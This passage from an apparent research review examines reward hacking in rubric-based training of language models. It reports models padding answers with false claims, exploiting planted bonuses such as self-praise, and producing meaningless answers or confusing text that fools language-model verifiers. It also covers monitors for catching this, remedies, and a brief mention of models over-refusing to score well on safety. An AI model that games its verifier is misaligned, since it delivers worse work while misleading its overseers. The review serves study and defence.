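| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the model had apparently just learned was wrong. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

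The strong verifier's steady rate of wrong credits may be mostly ordinary error. Before training, the panel considered about 29% of the medical criteria met, and 4.8% of the strong verifier's verdicts were false passes. So roughly one in six of its credits was already wrong, close to the 15–21% measured during training. These mistakes gave the model some undeserved reward, but there is little sign that it learned to exploit them.

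A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself show that the answers are getting worse, since the rate also rises when real improvements run out. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, help show whether they are. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, it ended at 0.316. By this measure, training with the weak verifier left the model better than it started, but more than half of the training brought no further improvement.

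Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort the reasons for 53,447 wrong credits. Three kinds of error occurred about equally often.

| Error | Share | Example in the memo task |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a half-met compound criterion | 36% | The memo gives the growth rate but not its cause |
| Credit for something only implied | 35% | The memo never states the total, but a reader could work it out |
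| Credit for something merely similar | 29% | The memo discusses profits where the criterion asks for sales |

The most common mistake, at 33% of all cases, was to pass a criterion when only some of its required parts were met. The grading instructions already told the verifier to fail a criterion if any part was unmet, so a reminder is not enough. An evaluator could make each required part a separate criterion, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

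Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, they also had the answers graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much per token. On medical prompts, the verifier's score rose to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science prompts, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600, and late in the run every answer reached the length limit. Stricter grading could explain why Sonnet's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the verifier's rose.

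### When the rubric leaves something out

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong verifier largely solved the first problem but not the second. The three panel judges compared the original model's answers with those of the model after medical training with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

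The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The longer answers covered more of the rubric's criteria but also contained more false claims and more padding.

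The rubrics rewarded this way of writing. The team classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while only 8.6% required the answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

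Even a criterion against errors may do little to discourage them if it is pass-or-fail. One false claim fails the criterion, so further false claims don't lower the score. Each extra claim might still meet some other criterion, which gives the agent a reason to keep writing. The weighted memo rubric has a similar weakness. Only its page limit discourages padding, and that limit counts for 1/24 of the score, so five extra pages of guesses would raise the total if they met one more major criterion.

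The large percentages make these results look more certain than they are. The judges without the rubric were told to penalise padding and pay special attention to false claims, so they were not neutral. No people compared the answers, and the team trained each version only once. On HealthBench prompts, the same kind of comparison favoured the original model in only 57% of cases with a clear majority. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the makeup of the rubrics and the decline in quality is only a correlation.

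In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate the true quality of an answer, so they needed no judges. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action, citing the facts that determined the decision, such as the user's role. The program works out exactly which facts those are.

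One training verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. It applied this rule correctly, but the rule did not penalize irrelevant facts. The verifier's average score reached 0.940, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the model had learned to cite nearly everything, for example eight facts where three were enough. Training the same model on the true quality instead raised that quality to 0.871. In ten further training runs under varied conditions, the faulty verifier always led to worse results than the exact one, though the size of the harm varied widely.

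### Which weaknesses models find

Plesner and colleagues found that models tolerate a fair amount of random error in their rewards. Arunkumar and colleagues also found that random errors slowed learning but did not lead to hacking, and that using a language-model judge did no harm in their experiments. The danger comes from errors that reliably favour some behaviour the model can produce.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such errors on purpose. They trained Qwen3 4B on this reward:

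reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

The bonus rewarded a certain choice of words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The team tested each one on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its ordinary score levelled off or fell.

This took from 68 to 478 steps, and was fastest when good early answers were about as likely as bad ones to have the feature. Self-praise, which was less common in good answers, took more than 450 steps on both kinds of prompt. A short training run can therefore show no problem only because it stopped too soon. The format spread slowly once the model had found it, probably because the small model had trouble producing it. When asked directly for the format, the model produced it only 66% of the time.

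Exploiting the bonus could reduce the model's real ability. Ordinary rubric training on the health prompts raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These experiments show how hacking develops, but not how common it is, because few real verifiers have a single fault worth as much as half of the maximum score.

An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal such a fault in a verifier. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems. A program compared each answer with the stored one, and a language model re-examined the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning this second verifier for accuracy raised its recall on a fixed set of answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

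The more accurate version of the verifier did worse in training than the original. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave jumped, while GPT-4o rated the same model's answers much more negatively. The model had learned to give certain meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. Its best average on the test problems was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the model trained with the original verifier and 55.0 for the one trained with the program alone.

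Another verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed reliable throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading answers more chance to influence a verifier. Verifier agents can't easily do without written reasoning, because they have to investigate a spreadsheet before they can judge it. But anyone can repeat the team's other test by giving a verifier hundreds of worthless answers and counting how many it accepts. The original verifier also accepted many of them. The model in training never exploited this, but a stronger model might have.

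### Warning signs during training

Grading thousands of answers with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal in the trained model's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers per prompt. They then calculate how likely the model would be to write the same answers with the rubric and without it:

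gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If a typical token has a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, the gap in log probability is ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ −0.69. The gap moves toward zero as the model learns to write what it would have written with the rubric, but without seeing it.

With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training. With the weak one, it stopped closing partway through, even though the verifier's rewards were still rising. In all four main runs, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Across the three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, compared with up to 1.81 points for choosing the one with the highest training reward.

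But this signal measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong verifier, it showed steady improvement while the judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model.

Wang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that reads the training logs and looks for features that become more common among high-scoring answers. They didn't tell the agent which feature they had planted. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. Every run contained a planted exploit, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

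### Evidence from agents that produce artefacts

All of these training experiments used written answers, so the results may not carry over to agents that produce files and send messages. A verifier agent that recalculates a total is harder to mislead than a judge that only reads the text. But the agent being trained can change the files the verifier relies on, which gives it more ways to earn a false pass.

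*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments that change while they work, describes a clear case of reward hacking during training. The benchmark's verifier supplied the reward. On search tasks, where the agent only has to record its result in a single action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complicated text that confused the language-model part of the verifier. The developers added a general check of the output's style, and the problem did not return in later experiments. The paper gives no rates for the exploit or the fix.

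Lau and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in their two small banking models, but the experiment gave it little chance to develop. Because the models learned only from attempts made before training, they could not try a trick, earn a reward for it and build on it in the next round. Their scores were also low, so they had plenty of room to improve without exploiting the rubric. In the experiments with written answers, the decline often began only after hundreds of training steps.

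An agent can get an undeserved pass without hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. The verifier wrongly passed that criterion, but nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting a weakness. In another case, partial feedback from the verifier enabled the agent to exploit the grading. That is a reason for caution when developers give an agent detailed critiques and then grade it with the same verifier.

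### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is a stronger verifier during training. It kept the exploitation rate low in both subjects and roughly halved the decline in overall quality, as measured by a judge without the rubric. However, it is expensive and cannot check for anything the rubric leaves out.

Developers can use a separate verifier that never supplies rewards to decide when to stop training. In the science run by Yang and colleagues, the best checkpoint scored 67.5% with the stronger judge, compared with an average of 50.4% over steps 400–600. Using the same judge to pick and score the best checkpoint inflates its score slightly, but by far less than 17 points. The judge has to be independent of the training verifier, however, and a judge that uses the same rubric will miss the same omissions.

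Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. All attempts at the same prompt are still graded on the same criteria. With about half of the criteria left out, the science score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, and the medical score was 30.1% instead of 28.2%. This slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, since the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping training early would have helped more. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the attempts, did worse than leaving the reward unchanged. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

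Developers can also test a verifier before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The verifier that ignored irrelevant facts preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. A verifier with frequent random errors did so 31% of the time but didn't lead to hacking, so it also matters whether the errors consistently favour bad work. For agents, the planted faults that Sanayei and colleagues used to test Sauron could serve the same purpose. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric itself before training.

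Adding criteria for what to avoid is the obvious fix for one-sided rubrics, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave testing this to future work. An agent could also satisfy such criteria without doing the task, since an empty memo contains no false claims. Shan and Shao describe a similar problem, in which models score well on safety by refusing reasonable requests.

Nobody can list every bad behavior in advance, so some developers add criteria as problems appear. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent with rubrics that change during training, and according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), these include rules against exploits that have just emerged. In *EvoRS* (2026), an AI agent revises the reward while another model trains. During a writing run, the agent added a penalty at step 15 because answers with leftover placeholders and template text were earning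 high rewards. During a role-play run, it rewrote the rubric to cover what was missing because clearly different answers were scoring within 0.01 of each other.

These cases show that a developer can repair a rubric during training, but they don't show how many exploits go unnoticed. Changing the rubric also makes scores from different stages hard to compare. Shan and Shao suggest grading a fixed set of answers repeatedly and checking whether their ranking stays the same, but they have not tested this.

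The evidence for gates is only indirect. The same survey describes StitchCUDA, a system that combines rubric rewards with rewards from running the code, so code that merely looks good earns nothing. But a gate only covers failures someone has foreseen, and if every attempt fails the gate, the agent has nothing to learn from, as with an all-or-nothing reward.

The most direct way to find what a rubric omits is to have people periodically judge whole tasks, because they can object to something that nobody wrote down. None of these training studies used such judgements to steer training, but a rough calculation shows how much time they would take. Suppose experts compare 30 pairs of results from before and after training, without knowing which is which. If they had no preference, they would be expected to choose the result from before training in 50% of pairs, with a standard error of 9 points.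 A share of 78%, like the one from the judges without the rubric, would be clear evidence of a preference. Experts in the GDPval study needed 109 minutes to review one piece of work, so reviewing both results in all 30 pairs would take about 110 hours. Reliably detecting a preference as small as the 57% on HealthBench would take more than 400 pairs, so for smaller declines developers will probably have to rely on model judges and have people check a sample of their verdicts.
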